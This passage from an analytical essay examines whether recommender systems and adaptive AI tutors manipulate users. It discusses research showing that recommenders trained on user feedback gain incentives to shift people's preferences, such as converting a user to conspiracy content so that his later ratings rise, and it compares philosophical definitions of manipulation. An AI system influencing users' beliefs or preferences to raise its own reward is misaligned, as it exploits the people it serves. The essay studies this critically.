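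Those results relied on direct knowledge of the simulated users' preferences, which no company has about real people. The researchers therefore repeated the test using a model trained only on records of users' choices. The penalty still worked, and the penalised recommender achieved a true total of 15.52. For the unpenalised recommender, the model estimated a total of 7.17, about twice the true total of 3.36, though it still ranked the two recommenders correctly.

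Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a recommender that plans ahead would manipulate preferences, and they say not all real settings will be like this. Their simulated users' only beliefs are about what the recommender will show them, so the experiment provides little direct evidence about belief influence.

A more basic difficulty is deciding what counts as the absence of a system. For a social media feed, it could mean random posts, the newest posts first, a competitor's feed, or no social media at all. Whether a feed looks harmful may depend on which of these it is compared with. Even random recommendations moved the simulated users, in roughly the opposite direction from the ordinary recommenders. The baseline may also be bad. If someone would have become more polarised without the feed, keeping her close to that path does her little good.

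For tutors, the comparison fails differently, because it penalises effective teaching. Suppose a student's chance of having mastered a rule would rise from 0.30 to 0.45 with a week of random exercises, but rises to 0.99 with the tutor. A penalty for departing from the baseline would apply to the gap of 0.54, which is the benefit of using the tutor. Carroll and colleagues accept that any list of safe shifts will be incomplete, so their method will flag some harmless systems, and among tutors it would flag the most effective ones first.

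Measuring how much a system has changed someone still requires a baseline. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, define influence as any difference from how a person would have developed if the system had done nothing. But the size of that difference doesn't show whether the change was good, which is why Ashton and Franklin object to safe shifts. Some people welcome the way a recommender changes them, and no causal comparison can separate the changes they welcome from the ones they don't.

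### Asking people who they want to become

Ashton and Franklin propose that recommenders learn people's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. Someone may enjoy a film and wish she didn't. One author dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, to avoid missing out on mushroom dishes. If a recipe app slowly brought this about, it would be changing the author's tastes in a direction the author had already chosen. Meta-preferences are also fairly stable. A nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy.

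They suggest that a recommender could ask for consent before showing something that is likely to change a user, much as film ratings warn people before they watch. It could also show users what it has inferred about their tastes, so that someone who has watched a few 1970s musicals can say it was a passing phase. In 2023, Carroll and colleagues similarly suggested that Facebook could ask people how much time they want to spend on it next month and take the answer into account. They pointed out that platforms have a conflict of interest here, and that it might be unethical to respect certain meta-preferences.

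This approach handles the maths tutor much better than a baseline does, at least for adults. A woman who signs up for an algebra course has asked the tutor for the change that the 0.54 gap measures.

Asking about one item at a time would miss gradual changes, though. *Transformative Experience*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes how love changes people in small steps. Smiling at someone or having coffee or dinner with her isn't transformative, but decades later the relationship may have changed a person's whole approach to life. A feed could change a user the same way. If it asked permission before each video, she might reasonably say yes every time without ever considering whether she wanted to become the person a year of those videos would make her.

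People may also be unable to judge a change in advance. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches someone something she could not have learned without having it, and personally transformative if it substantially revises her core preferences or her experience of being herself (both definitions are quoted in Friedman 2015, *Epistemically Transformative Experience*). In the talk *The Transformative Experience*, Paul (2014) imagines a one-time chance to become a vampire. All your friends have already done it and say it is amazing, but they are vampires now, so it's hard to know what their advice is worth to a human.

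*Expecting the Unexpected*, a reply to Paul, argues that new experiences often resemble familiar ones closely enough for people to estimate how much they would like them. This seems right for most of what a maths tutor teaches, since a student who has learned fractions has some idea of what algebra will be like. The argument is less convincing when a student wonders whether she might come to love the subject.

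In *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, the philosopher Agnes Callard (2017) distinguishes between self-cultivation and aspiration. A self-cultivator changes to serve something she already values, as when someone studies vocabulary to get through translation exercises faster. She can see beforehand what she will gain. An aspirant is trying to acquire a new value and has only a dim sense of what it is. One of Callard's examples is Bill, who has never been a fan of classical music but takes a class and buys a subscription to the symphony. If Bill said he was doing it for the intrinsic value of music, it would sound hollow, because he doesn't appreciate that value yet.

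Callard thinks that college students are often like Bill. They are aspirants, who need help but do the work of changing themselves. They can't be informed consumers of their education, because they are there partly to learn what is worth wanting, but their teachers shouldn't treat them like children and decide for them. In *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), Callard argues that an aspirant can act rationally if she knows that her appreciation of a value is defective and feels the need to improve it.

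For software, the account suggests asking whether a person is changing her own preferences in response to reasons she can see, even if she sees them poorly. A tutor that helps a student who is struggling to see the point of proofs would pass this test. A program that made her fond of proofs by pairing them with pleasant music would fail, even though her preferences might end up the same.

The account is controversial. *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a review of Callard's book on the subject, accepts that she is describing something real but finds her theory of it "more baffling than enlightening", partly because her aspirants seem to respect their pursuits without wanting to engage in them. Her account also doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones, because Callard says she assumes the changes are for the better. Someone who spends her evenings trying to understand a conspiracy theory,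 with an obscure sense that it contains something important, also looks a lot like an aspirant.

An adult can ask to be taught mathematics, but most pupils who use a tutor at school did not choose the tutor, the subject or the school. Callard quotes the philosopher Harry Brighouse, who points out that anyone uneasy about deciding what is good for a child should be just as uneasy about forcing her to sit still in a building for seven hours a day. Parents and teachers act on the principle that they know better. Callard thinks this is appropriate in elementary school and disrespectful by college, with high school somewhere in between.

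The consent step in the argument from maths exercises is therefore weakest where tutors are most common. If it is acceptable to change a nine-year-old's beliefs about fractions, that is because adults have good grounds for thinking it will benefit her. Her agreement matters, but it isn't enough to justify the change.

### When the influence produces the approval

If people can't judge a change beforehand, perhaps they can judge it afterwards. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein applied this kind of test to nudges, which are changes to how a choice is presented that leave all the options open, such as listing the healthy dishes first on a menu. They consider a nudge acceptable if it leaves people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, finds the test useful when people have clear preferences beforehand or are struggling with self-control.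 He finds it ambiguous in some other cases, because sometimes the nudge produces the preferences that people use to judge it, and sometimes people would be happy with either of two opposite nudges. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, conclude that the test gives no unique answer for life-changing experiences. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, worries more generally that people don't have a stable ranking of preferences to serve as the standard.

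The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues shows what could happen if a recommender were trained to pass such a test. In their example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, and he rates the first one he sees at −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one at +100. A system that adds up his ratings as he gives them gets −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 over three steps, so it has an incentive to convert him. A system that scores every video by his final opinion gets an even higher total, because the converted Bob approves of the first video too. It would convert him even if it had only one step. Carroll and colleagues call this standard a "carte blanche" for influence.

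They also note that the influence can look desirable in a different story with the same mathematics. If the videos were maths lessons, Bob would be a reluctant pupil who hated the first lesson and came to love the subject, and we might approve of what the system did. We can't determine from the numbers which story applies.

A system that used only Bob's original preferences would protect him from the conspiracy videos. But if he were already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would keep him that way, and would pull him back if he began to change his mind. Derek, in another example, longs to be a poet but would dislike a poet's life once he had it. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was unhappy.

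A nudge can lead people to a life they value much less, even if they prefer its outcome when asked both before and after. Pettigrew (2023) gives an example in *Nudging for changing selves*. Someone without children values being a parent at 128 and being child-free at 120. If she adopts a child, she will value these lives at only 12 and 8. She prefers being a parent both before and after, so a nudge to adopt passes both tests. But it takes her from a life she would value at 120 to one she values at 12.

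Pettigrew's solution is to average the judgments of a person's different selves, weighted by how much she cares about each. If she gives her present self three times as much weight as her future self, adopting is worth ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99. This is less than 120, so the nudge fails.

In another case, someone mildly prefers to stay child-free, by 12 to 8, but would value being a parent at 128 after adopting. With the same weights, adopting is worth ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, so the nudge passes. Pettigrew had earlier said that approving such a nudge seemed wrong, because the government would be changing the person's goals as well as her choice. The averaging method seems prone to this problem, since any influence can pass if it makes people pleased enough with the result. The value of Bob's conversion is ¾ × (−100) + ¼ × 100 = −50, which is reassuring, but it would break even if the converted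 Bob rated the videos at 300. Pettigrew allows people to give no weight to a future self whose values they find morally abhorrent. That may well be right for Bob, but then the verdict depends on a moral judgment rather than on his approval. Pettigrew also acknowledges that many people have never settled on any weights.

Ashton and Franklin see a similar loophole in their own proposal. A recommender that had to obey people's meta-preferences could try to change those first, and then change their ordinary preferences with permission. They don't know how easy this would be.

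In 2024, Carroll and colleagues compared eight standards for judging a system that can change its users, including Bob's ratings as he gives them, his final opinion and his original preferences. All eight either allowed influence that seems undesirable or were too cautious to be practical. The most cautious, which they devised, accepts a system only if every version of the person that could come about would consider it at least as good as no system. A tutor could meet this standard for a student who wants to pass her algebra exam now and will be glad to have passed it later. For Bob and the reluctant pupil, whose numbers are identical, the only acceptable system is one that does nothing. A school that followed this standard therefore could not teach mathematics to anyone who started out hating it. The standard also requires knowing what "no system" means, which raises the baseline problem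 again.

These examples are mostly about preferences. Many beliefs, such as those about algebra, can also be judged by whether they are true, which doesn't depend on what anyone prefers. Carroll and colleagues mention the possibility of judging a system by what people would think of it if their beliefs were correct, so that it couldn't gain by deceiving them. This test would be much easier to apply to algebra than to immigration policy.

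Checking whether a statement is true isn't a complete test for manipulation either. Carroll and colleagues (2023) point out that someone who wants to stop you from boarding a plane can tell you about real, recent crashes.

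## The view that manipulation depends on how the influence works

Many philosophers think that whether influence is manipulative depends on how it works. Someone who keeps a nervous traveller at home by telling her about real plane crashes hasn't lied to her and may not have harmed her. If this is manipulation, the fault seems to be that the speaker picks vivid facts for their effect, and these facts make flying feel more dangerous than it is. On this view, a tutor can have a strong incentive to change what a student believes, and succeed, without manipulating her.

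The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which the philosopher Robert Noggle revised in March 2026, sorts most definitions of manipulation into three rough families, which treat it as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure. Noggle treats what manipulation is and when it is wrong as separate questions, and few philosophers think it is always wrong. For example, a teacher might manipulate a student into taking a class that opens up new careers for her. So a definition that classes a tutoring system as manipulative is a reason for suspicion, but doesn't settle whether a school should use the system.

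Five invented systems will help to compare the definitions:

- Silent difficulty: an algebra tutor sets harder exercises after a run of right answers and doesn't tell the student.
- Simplified falsehood: an arithmetic tutor teaches seven-year-olds that you can't take 5 from 3, and plans to introduce negative numbers later.
- Streaks and praise: a language tutor counts how many days in a row someone has practised, resets the count to zero if she misses a day, and tells her "Brilliant!" after careless work.
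- One-sided selection: a news recommender whose owners oppose nuclear power shows accurate stories about accidents and leaves out equally accurate ones about safety.
- Time-tuned feed: a video feed picks whatever will keep each user watching longest, and everything it shows happens to be true.

### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. The influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting her. If she ever finds out, she does so afterwards and feels played.

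Targeted advertising is the best case for this definition. In 2017, an Australian newspaper revealed internal Facebook documents about the company's alleged ability to detect when teenagers felt insecure. Facebook said it had never used this to target ads. Suppose another company did, and showed a girl an ad for a diet product when she felt worst about herself. She would see an ordinary ad and think that buying the product was her own idea.

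The standard counterexample to the view that manipulation must be hidden is an open guilt trip. Janice has booked a holiday in New York, which her father thinks is too dangerous. Over a weekend he keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. Anne Barnhill, the philosopher who devised the case, notes that a guilt trip can be obvious to its target. Nagging and peer pressure are also hard to miss.

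Susser and colleagues suspect that people who use guilt openly have usually tried to hide their strategy and failed. Once Janice sees what her father is doing, she can take it into account like any other influence, so strictly speaking he has only attempted to manipulate her. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, finds this hard to accept. It would mean that whether a car salesman manipulates a customer depends on whether she notices what he is doing, though he does the same thing either way. It also suggests that victims could end manipulation by paying closer attention, which would shift policy towards educating users and away from restraining companies. Klenk describes a moderate Republican who knows that the radicals she follows on Twitter are trying to provoke her emotionally, but who still becomes more resentful of the left.

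The silent-difficulty tutor raises the opposite problem, because its influence is hidden but hardly anyone would call it manipulation. The student can't see the tutor's estimate of 0.71 or the rule that uses it to assign a harder exercise. Susser and colleagues sometimes shorten their definition to "manipulation is hidden influence", which would mean that the tutor manipulates every student who uses it.

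Their full definition does not count the tutor as manipulative, because it requires the exploitation of a weakness. A gap in a student's algebra is a weakness of a sort, but the tutor targets it only to close it. Susser and colleagues make a similar distinction among nudges. Nutrition labels help people to choose more carefully. Putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria takes advantage of a bias, so it is plausibly manipulative, even though it may be justified. But the tutor's innocence now depends entirely on the difference between exploitation and correction, and not at all on secrecy. That difference is close to the distinction between bad and good influence that we wanted the definition to explain.

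The philosopher Alan Strudler has a narrower test that may help. Under this test, someone is manipulated if a chain of events changes her behaviour only because she is unaware of it. Most adaptive sequencing doesn't depend on secrecy. The Pittsburgh tutors worked even though they showed students the tutors' estimates as rows of bars. But suppose a student freezes at the word "hard" and can solve the same problem if she thinks it's routine. A tutor that hides the difficulty for this reason relies on her ignorance. By Strudler's test it manipulates her, although many good teachers would do the same.

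### Bypassing reason

Perhaps hidden influence is worrying because people can't think about what they can't see. In that case, we could define manipulation as influence that gets around a person's reasoning altogether. The clearest example is subliminal advertising as people usually imagine it, where a message too brief to notice sends someone off to buy a Coke. (Noggle thinks that real subliminal advertising almost certainly has nothing like this power.)

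The strict definition excludes nearly everything people call manipulation. Janice, for example, thinks about her trip all weekend, and her father's tactic depends on her doing so. A looser version, which counts every non-rational influence, includes too much. Someone who dresses up for a job interview gives the employer little evidence about what she is like on an ordinary day, but she isn't manipulating anyone. Graphic warnings about smoking may tell smokers nothing new, but they aren't obviously manipulative either.

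Some recent accounts hold that manipulation works against reason but needn't bypass it. The philosopher Massimo Renzo argues that a manipulator exploits someone's ability to act on reasons to make her respond to them badly. This fits the nervous traveller, since her own reasoning about risk keeps her at home. But there are many kinds of reasons. A student with an exam may have a reason to practise tonight and a reason to go to bed. Until we know which reasons a manipulator must interfere with, it's hard to apply the account to a tutor that keeps her up.

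An algebra exercise is useless unless the student thinks, so the silent-difficulty tutor doesn't bypass her reason in any sense. The time-tuned feed comes closer to bypassing reason, because a user may watch for an hour without deciding to if the next video starts by itself, although she can usually notice this and stop.

### Trickery, and lessons that are false for now

Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters less to the choice at hand. The example that best fits this view is Iago, who tricks Othello into false beliefs and unwarranted jealousy. The usual counterexamples are nagging and peer pressure, which need not involve trickery, as when a teenager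 pesters her parents for a phone.

Simplified lessons are a difficult case for this account. A teacher who tells a child that you can't take 5 from 3 knows that the answer is −2. She is deliberately giving the child a belief she thinks is false, which literally meets the definition of manipulation, but it seems wrong to call this manipulation.

Other versions of the account are less likely to count a teacher's simplification as manipulation. Barnhill's definition covers only lapses that typically aren't in the person's interest, or probably aren't in the present case. A child who would be baffled by negative numbers is better off learning about them later. Robert Goodin, a political theorist, counts an influence as manipulative if it is both deceptive and contrary to the person's presumed will. An adult starting a physics course would presumably agree to learn a simplified model of the atom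 first, if someone explained that it was simplified, but it's harder to say what a seven-year-old would agree to.

An easier solution is often to say something true. "With the numbers we have so far, you can't take 5 from 3" is accurate, and a child can follow it.

A teacher who uses the falsehood is excused largely because she plans to correct it, so the correction has to come. A class on a fixed curriculum will reach negative numbers together, but adaptive sequencing sends students along different routes, and some will stop using the software before they reach that topic. In the meantime, a tutor rewarded for right answers may be marking "impossible" as correct for 3 − 5, which strengthens the false belief. Designers could have the tutor record which simplifications each student has met and whether it has corrected them.

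The one-sided recommender makes no false statements, but it probably still counts as trickery, because it draws attention to accidents and away from everything else relevant to nuclear power. The account's supporters disagree about whose ideals to use. In 1996, Noggle asked whether the influencer regarded the resulting state as faulty. On that view, owners who sincerely believe that only accidents matter aren't manipulating anyone. Others, such as the philosopher Jason Hanna, ask whether the state really is faulty, so sincerity is no defence. Hanna's version seems better suited to recommenders, since readers get the same stories whatever the owners believe.

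### Pressure, streaks and praise

A doctor makes it clear that she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that he needs it, but he takes it to stay on good terms with her. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King used this case in 1986 to argue that manipulation lies between persuasion, which exerts no pressure, and coercion, which leaves no reasonable choice. Emotional blackmail and nagging fit this account well, but Iago's manipulation of Othello doesn't, because he puts no pressure on him. Most philosophers who discuss manipulative pressure say only that some manipulation works through pressure. Some pressure also doesn't seem manipulative. A homework deadline puts pressure on students, but it does so openly and applies to everyone. The philosopher Joel Rudinow argues that pressure is manipulative only when it plays on a supposed weakness in the target.

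A long streak puts pressure on a language student because she doesn't want to lose it. The count is accurate and she knows what it's for, so the streak involves no secrecy or trickery. Noggle's newer theory, which first appeared at length in a 2025 book, helps decide whether the streak manipulates her. *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (Noggle, 2026) discusses this theory, which defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. The mistake is a faulty belief or emotion in cases of trickery, and akrasia (acting against your own better judgment) in cases of manipulative pressure.

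A student who opens the app at 11:55 p.m. to save her streak, even though she thinks she should be asleep, has made a mistake of this kind, so the streak would manipulate her. The same feature would help a student who wants to practise every day but tends to forget, because it reminds her to do what she thinks best. A designer could reduce the risk of manipulation by letting students pause the streak or turn it off.

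The philosopher Shlomo Cohen has criticised the theory. Pressure also may not always work through akrasia. For example, a parent who buys their child a phone to end a month of nagging may have sensibly decided that peace is worth the money.

Praise raises a different problem because it carries information. A student who reads "You remembered to change the sign" learns what she did right. "Brilliant!" after a careless guess gives her a false belief about her work or unwarranted pride, and either would be trickery on Noggle's 1996 account. The designers may mean well, but the philosopher Marcia Baron argues that people can manipulate others recklessly, by trying to get them to do something without much caring how. A company that adds cheerful messages because they increase daily use, without asking whether students have earned them, seems to fit that description.

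One defence of unearned praise is that a discouraged child may need some encouragement before she will try again, and a kind exaggeration might do her more good than harm. But designers can usually find something true for the tutor to praise, such as her persistence. If the tutor praises her whatever she does, she can no longer learn anything from its praise.

Perhaps we should also hold software to a higher standard than a kind teacher. In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney (2025) starts from the worry that language models could deceive people on an unprecedented scale, and argues for stricter rules against deception and manipulation in AI-generated content than we ordinarily apply to humans. A white lie that a teacher tells one pupil could reach millions through a popular tutoring program.

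### Indifference to reasons

On Klenk's own definition, M manipulates S if M aims to get S to do, think or feel something by some method, and disregards whether that method reveals to S any reasons she has for doing so. Klenk called this careless influence in 2021, but Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, prefers "indifference" because many manipulators plan their schemes with great care.

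The definition covers Janice's father, who chooses guilt because it works. The strongest example supporting it is probably a politician described by the philosopher Moti Gorin. She gives voters sound arguments, but only because she expects the arguments to win the election. She isn't hiding a falsehood or pressuring anyone. Klenk thinks she still manipulates the voters, because she cares only about what works.

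The definition also suits software because it doesn't require bad intentions. Klenk's blog post for Cardiff University, *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024), describes a designer who wants a good website and runs an automated test of different versions. The software picks the version that gets the best results, which happens to contain an exploitative trick, though nobody chose it for being exploitative. For recommenders, Klenk looks at what explains their recommendations. YouTube's "watch next" system may suggest an extremist video because it will hold a viewer's attention, without considering whether she has any reason to watch it.

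The standard objection is that the definition covers too much. Parents often get small children to do things without showing them why, and most sellers don't try to show buyers what reasons they have. Klenk accepts that these are cases of manipulation and replies that manipulation isn't bad in itself. The reply is consistent, but it weakens the complaint against feeds. If a feed manipulates people only in the sense that a parent does by turning bedtime into a game, critics still have to explain what is wrong with it.

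A feed that maximises clicks illustrates the problem with the indifference account, even if everything the feed shows is true. Suppose two science feeds show a reader the same ten accurate articles today. An editor chose the articles for the first feed because they explain things worth knowing, and software chose them for the second because people like her tend to click on them. On the indifference account, only the second feed manipulates her, although both give her the same words and the same reasons to believe them. A defender could answer that the feeds match only by luck, since the software will switch to gossip if that gets more clicks tomorrow and the editor won't. That is a good reason to trust the editor more, but it doesn't obviously show that the software manipulated the reader today.

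The same reasoning may also count ordinary tutors as manipulative. A tutor that searches for the sequence of exercises that produces the most right answers at the end is not choosing them to reveal reasons. If a trick for passing tests produced more right answers than an explanation, it would teach the trick. Klenk suggests asking whether the designers would have chosen a method of influence even if it revealed no reasons. For many tutors the answer could be mixed. Teachers may have written the exercises to show why a method works, while the software orders them without regard to that purpose. The definition doesn't specify whether the writing or the ordering of the exercises matters more. The same problem would arise for a feed that ranks articles by clicks from a pool chosen by an editor.

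### The five cases compared

The table applies each definition to the five systems, using "bypassing reason" in its strict sense. The entries are judgments that a defender of one of the definitions might dispute.

| | Hidden influence | Bypassing reason | Trickery | Pressure | Indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent difficulty | No, unless it exploits a weakness | No | No | No | Depends on why designers chose the exercises |
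| Simplified falsehood | Probably yes | No | Yes, unless it must also be against the child's interest | No | No, if it helps the child see why a method works |
| Streaks and praise | Praise yes, streaks no | No | Praise yes, streaks no | Streaks yes, praise no | Yes, if designers chose them only to increase use |
| One-sided selection | Yes | No | Yes, but perhaps not if the owners are sincere | No | Depends on why the owners chose the stories |
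| Time-tuned feed | Disputed | Partly, if watching becomes automatic | Not clearly | No | Yes |

Telling a child that you can't take 5 from 3 probably counts as hidden influence, because Susser and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation. The child can't tell that the rule is false, and the tutor relies on her trust. The indifference account gives the better answer here. A teacher may state the rule to help the child see, with counters, what taking away means, and such a teacher is not indifferent to whether she understands.

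The indifference account looks weaker for one-sided selection. Suppose activists show readers stories about accidents because they think these stories give the reasons that ought to move them. The activists are trying to reveal some of the reasons, so under this account they wouldn't be manipulating readers, but a cynic who ran the same feed would be. The hidden-influence account avoids this result because it focuses on the readers, who can't easily notice stories that never appear.

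The feed tuned for time spent causes the most disagreement. Many users know that it is designed to take up their time, but they don't know which particular weakness it exploits in each of them, and the company may not know either. Susser and colleagues require manipulation to be intentional, and it isn't clear that anybody intended to exploit that weakness. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle describes several possible responses to such systems. One could drop the requirement of intention, keep it and say that the feed doesn't manipulate, say that the feed manipulates in a looser sense, or blame designers who didn't take enough care to prevent it. Cappuccio, Sandis and Wyatt argue in a chapter of *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), edited by Jongepier and Klenk, that manipulation of this kind emerges from the whole system and can't be traced to any one person's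 intentions.

Most people would probably clear the first two tutors of manipulation and worry about the other three systems. None of the columns matches that judgment exactly. The indifference account comes closest, provided the tutors' designers chose their material to reveal reasons and the recommender's owners did not.

Some philosophers conclude that no definition will work. Cohen argues that "manipulation" is a cluster concept, so an influence is more or less manipulative depending on how many of the typical features it has and to what degree. Barnhill recommends asking which feature of an influence prompted the complaint, and whether that feature is a problem. This seems the most practical advice for tutors, since unearned praise and a streak that makes students anxious need different remedies. But fixing one feature can make another worse, as Klenk points out in discussing definitions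 that list several alternatives. Showing a struggling student every estimate of her ability would make a tutor more transparent, but it might also discourage her.

### Teaching and indoctrination

Philosophers of education call changing beliefs in the wrong way "indoctrination". They have proposed four tests for it, based on what someone teaches (content), how she teaches it (method), why she teaches it (intention) and how it affects the student (outcome). Ranalli (2022), in *Indoctrination*, sorts the main theories by content, method and outcome, and asks whether some indoctrination might be necessary or even good.

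Content alone is a poor test of manipulation. A teacher can present a religious doctrine fairly, with arguments for and against it, or drill true facts in a way that discourages questions.

The test of method is whether the teaching gets around students' ability to reason. *The limits of indoctrination talk* (Blog of the APA, 2026) says one sign of this is that a teacher instils beliefs with no regard for argument or evidence. A tutor that only sets exercises could be accused of this, because a student can reach a mastery estimate of 0.95 for dividing both sides of an equation by a number without ever learning why the rule works. But children often memorise multiplication tables in much the same way, and hardly anyone calls that indoctrination.

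The philosopher Ivan Snook defined indoctrination as teaching with the intention that pupils believe something regardless of the evidence. The designers of an adaptive tutor rarely intend this. They may reward right answers without considering why students give them, which is closer to Klenk's indifference. In *Another Look At Indoctrination*, Casement (1983) argued that indoctrination doesn't require intention, and that the debate over method, content and intention neglected the learner's experience.

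Outcome is probably the most useful test for software, because designers can measure whether a student can later think critically about what she has learned. For example, a student who has only practised dividing both sides may divide x² = 3x by x, get x = 3 and stop. A student who understands the rule knows that she can't divide by x if x is 0, so she checks that case and finds the second solution, x = 0. Both may have perfect records on equations like 2x = 12. A tutor could set a few problems like x² = 3x and report the results separately from its usual estimate.

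In history or politics, a similar test might ask students for the best evidence against their own opinion. Teachers would find the answers harder to mark, and people with different political views would probably disagree about the marks.

Education researchers have also debated whether teaching is a kind of persuasion. The comparison has some support, since students arrive with beliefs of their own and a good lesson gives them reasons to change the mistaken ones. The comparison works less well for beginners. Susser and colleagues describe rational persuasion as offering reasons that people can think about and evaluate, but a seven-year-old has to take much of what she learns on trust. If all influence other than persuasion and coercion were manipulation, much of primary education would be manipulation.

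The comparison can also mislead with older students. A persuader succeeds when people agree. But a lesson on the causes of a disputed war might be excellent even if half the class is unconvinced by the teacher's view, as long as the students understand the argument and can say what is wrong with it. Software rewarded for agreement would score that lesson as a failure.

### Legitimate and manipulative uses of AI in teaching

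Richter (2025), in *The ethical acceptability of personalization via intelligent systems in education*, judges teaching software by the learner's autonomy, which has three levels. Operational autonomy concerns the choice of means, such as which exercise to do next. Strategic autonomy concerns the choice of goals within a wider plan. Moral autonomy is the ability to recognise principles as one's own reasons for acting, and responsibility at this level can't pass to a machine. Richter turns these levels into questions a school could ask about whether a student can skip an exercise, whether the software offers other learning paths, and whether the student can refuse to use it without getting a lower grade.

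One system that fails, in Richter's view, is by Jia and colleagues, who used it in courses at Peking University and in mathematics software for schoolchildren. It monitors whether a student is in front of the screen. If she stops responding for a while, it asks where she is or reminds her to continue, and in a drill it can tell her to work faster. Richter objects that this trains behaviour and leaves no room for students to learn to direct themselves.

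The silent-difficulty tutor does worse by Richter's standard than by most of the philosophical definitions. When software recommends a learning path, Richter wants it to be transparent enough for the student to adapt her strategy or commit to the one offered. Otherwise the software is paternalistic. Yet Richter also says that a book recommender needn't explain its suggestions, since students can ignore them and may enjoy finding out for themselves why a book was helpful. If the difference is that students are free to refuse, a tutor that a school requires should give its students more explanation than one they choose.

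Richter also prefers recommenders that ask people what they want to those that infer it from their behaviour, and cites studies that found little difference in how well the two perform. That finding may not apply to tutors. A student who has misunderstood a rule often doesn't know it, so asking her which rules she has mastered would be less informative than watching her solve problems. Richter considers streaks and other game-like rewards acceptable in some cases, such as when a language app states the learning outcome so that the student can commit to it. But competition and rewards can absorb people so much that they stop thinking about their other goals.

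However, Klenk and Hancock (2019) argue in *Autonomy and online manipulation* that someone can be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous, and that researchers need to test whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy. A tutor could therefore pass all of Richter's checks and still give its students unearned praise.

In *Manipulation and Deception in Generative AI-Mediated Education*, Pietarinen and Shi (2026) propose a research programme to separate legitimate teaching with generative AI from manipulative and deceptive uses. The first of its three principles concerns when influence becomes manipulation or deception, and the second concerns whether a tool supports or replaces students' judgment and imagination. The third is meant to protect students' intellectual virtues and their agency as knowers, partly against schools' tendency to pursue measurable scores instead of education.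 The planned results include a "legitimacy audit" and design rules, such as giving reasons, letting students contest what the software tells them, and expressing only as much confidence as the evidence supports.

That last rule would discourage a tutor from calling careless work brilliant, and would lead it to say "with the numbers we have so far" when teaching subtraction. The rules about reasons and contesting would help a student who wanted to know why her exercises had suddenly become harder. But Pietarinen and Shi still have to define and test the thresholds, including the point at which encouragement or simplification becomes manipulation.

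## Does choosing what people see change what they believe?

The one-sided news recommender in the last section showed only accurate stories. To see how far such a system could move someone's beliefs, suppose there are ten published findings on whether a new reactor design is dangerous. All ten are true and equally strong. Five of them each double the odds that the design is dangerous, and the other five each halve those odds.

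A reader starts out undecided, at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. The recommender shows her only three findings, all of which suggest danger. Each one doubles her odds, so they rise to 8 to 1, and she is now 8/9, or 89%, sure that the design is dangerous. She has read nothing false and has weighed each finding correctly. If she later reads the other seven findings, two each double her odds and five each halve them, which brings her odds to 8 × 4 / 32 = 1, or 50%.

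She mistakenly treated the three findings as a fair sample. Three drawn at random from the ten would all have suggested danger only one time in twelve.

### If the reader knows how the items were chosen

Suppose each finding comes from a separate test, which suggests danger two times in three if the design is dangerous and one time in three if it is safe. The reader knows that there were ten tests, and that the recommender shows three results suggesting danger whenever there are at least three. From seeing three such results, she learns only that at least three of the ten tests suggested danger. The chance of this is 99.7% if the design is dangerous and 70.1% if it is safe, so her odds rise only to 0.997/0.701, or about 1.4 to 1.

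| What she believes about the selection | Her estimate after three alarming findings |
|---|---|
| Someone picked the three at random | 89% |
| Random and slanted selection are equally likely | 64% |
| The recommender shows three alarming findings whenever it can | 59% |
| As in the row above, and she knows the ten split evenly | 50% |

A reader who only suspects that the findings were selected to favor one side still forms fairly accurate beliefs, because three alarming findings in a row suggest that someone chose them for being alarming.

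Telling people how a feed works can protect them from overconfidence, but it doesn't give them the findings the feed leaves out. In this example, if nine of the ten findings had suggested danger, she would have seen the same sort of selection and stopped at the same 59%, when the full evidence would have justified more than 99%.

### Can, always, and by how much

The example shows that selection can change beliefs, at least for someone who responds to evidence. It doesn't show that this always happens or that the change is large.

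The argument that influence is unavoidable needs something close to "always". But a reader may already know the three findings, distrust the newspaper, or scroll past. (One could make "always" true by definition, because anyone who watches a video comes to believe that she has watched it, but nobody is arguing about that.)

People who worry about feeds are mostly worried that they change beliefs by a large amount. Few posts are as informative as the findings in the example. If each item shifted the odds by 2% instead of doubling them, three one-sided items would move the reader from 50% to about 51.5%, a change no survey would detect. A hundred such items would move her to 88%. A short experiment could therefore find no effect even if years of use changed beliefs a great deal, so we need to consider how long each experiment lasted as well as what it found.

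### Beliefs about films

Few experiments on recommenders have asked people directly what they believe. One that did, *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Kluver and colleagues, 2022), followed 1,006 users of MovieLens for six months in 2021. MovieLens is a free, non-commercial website that predicts how many stars users would give to films they haven't seen.

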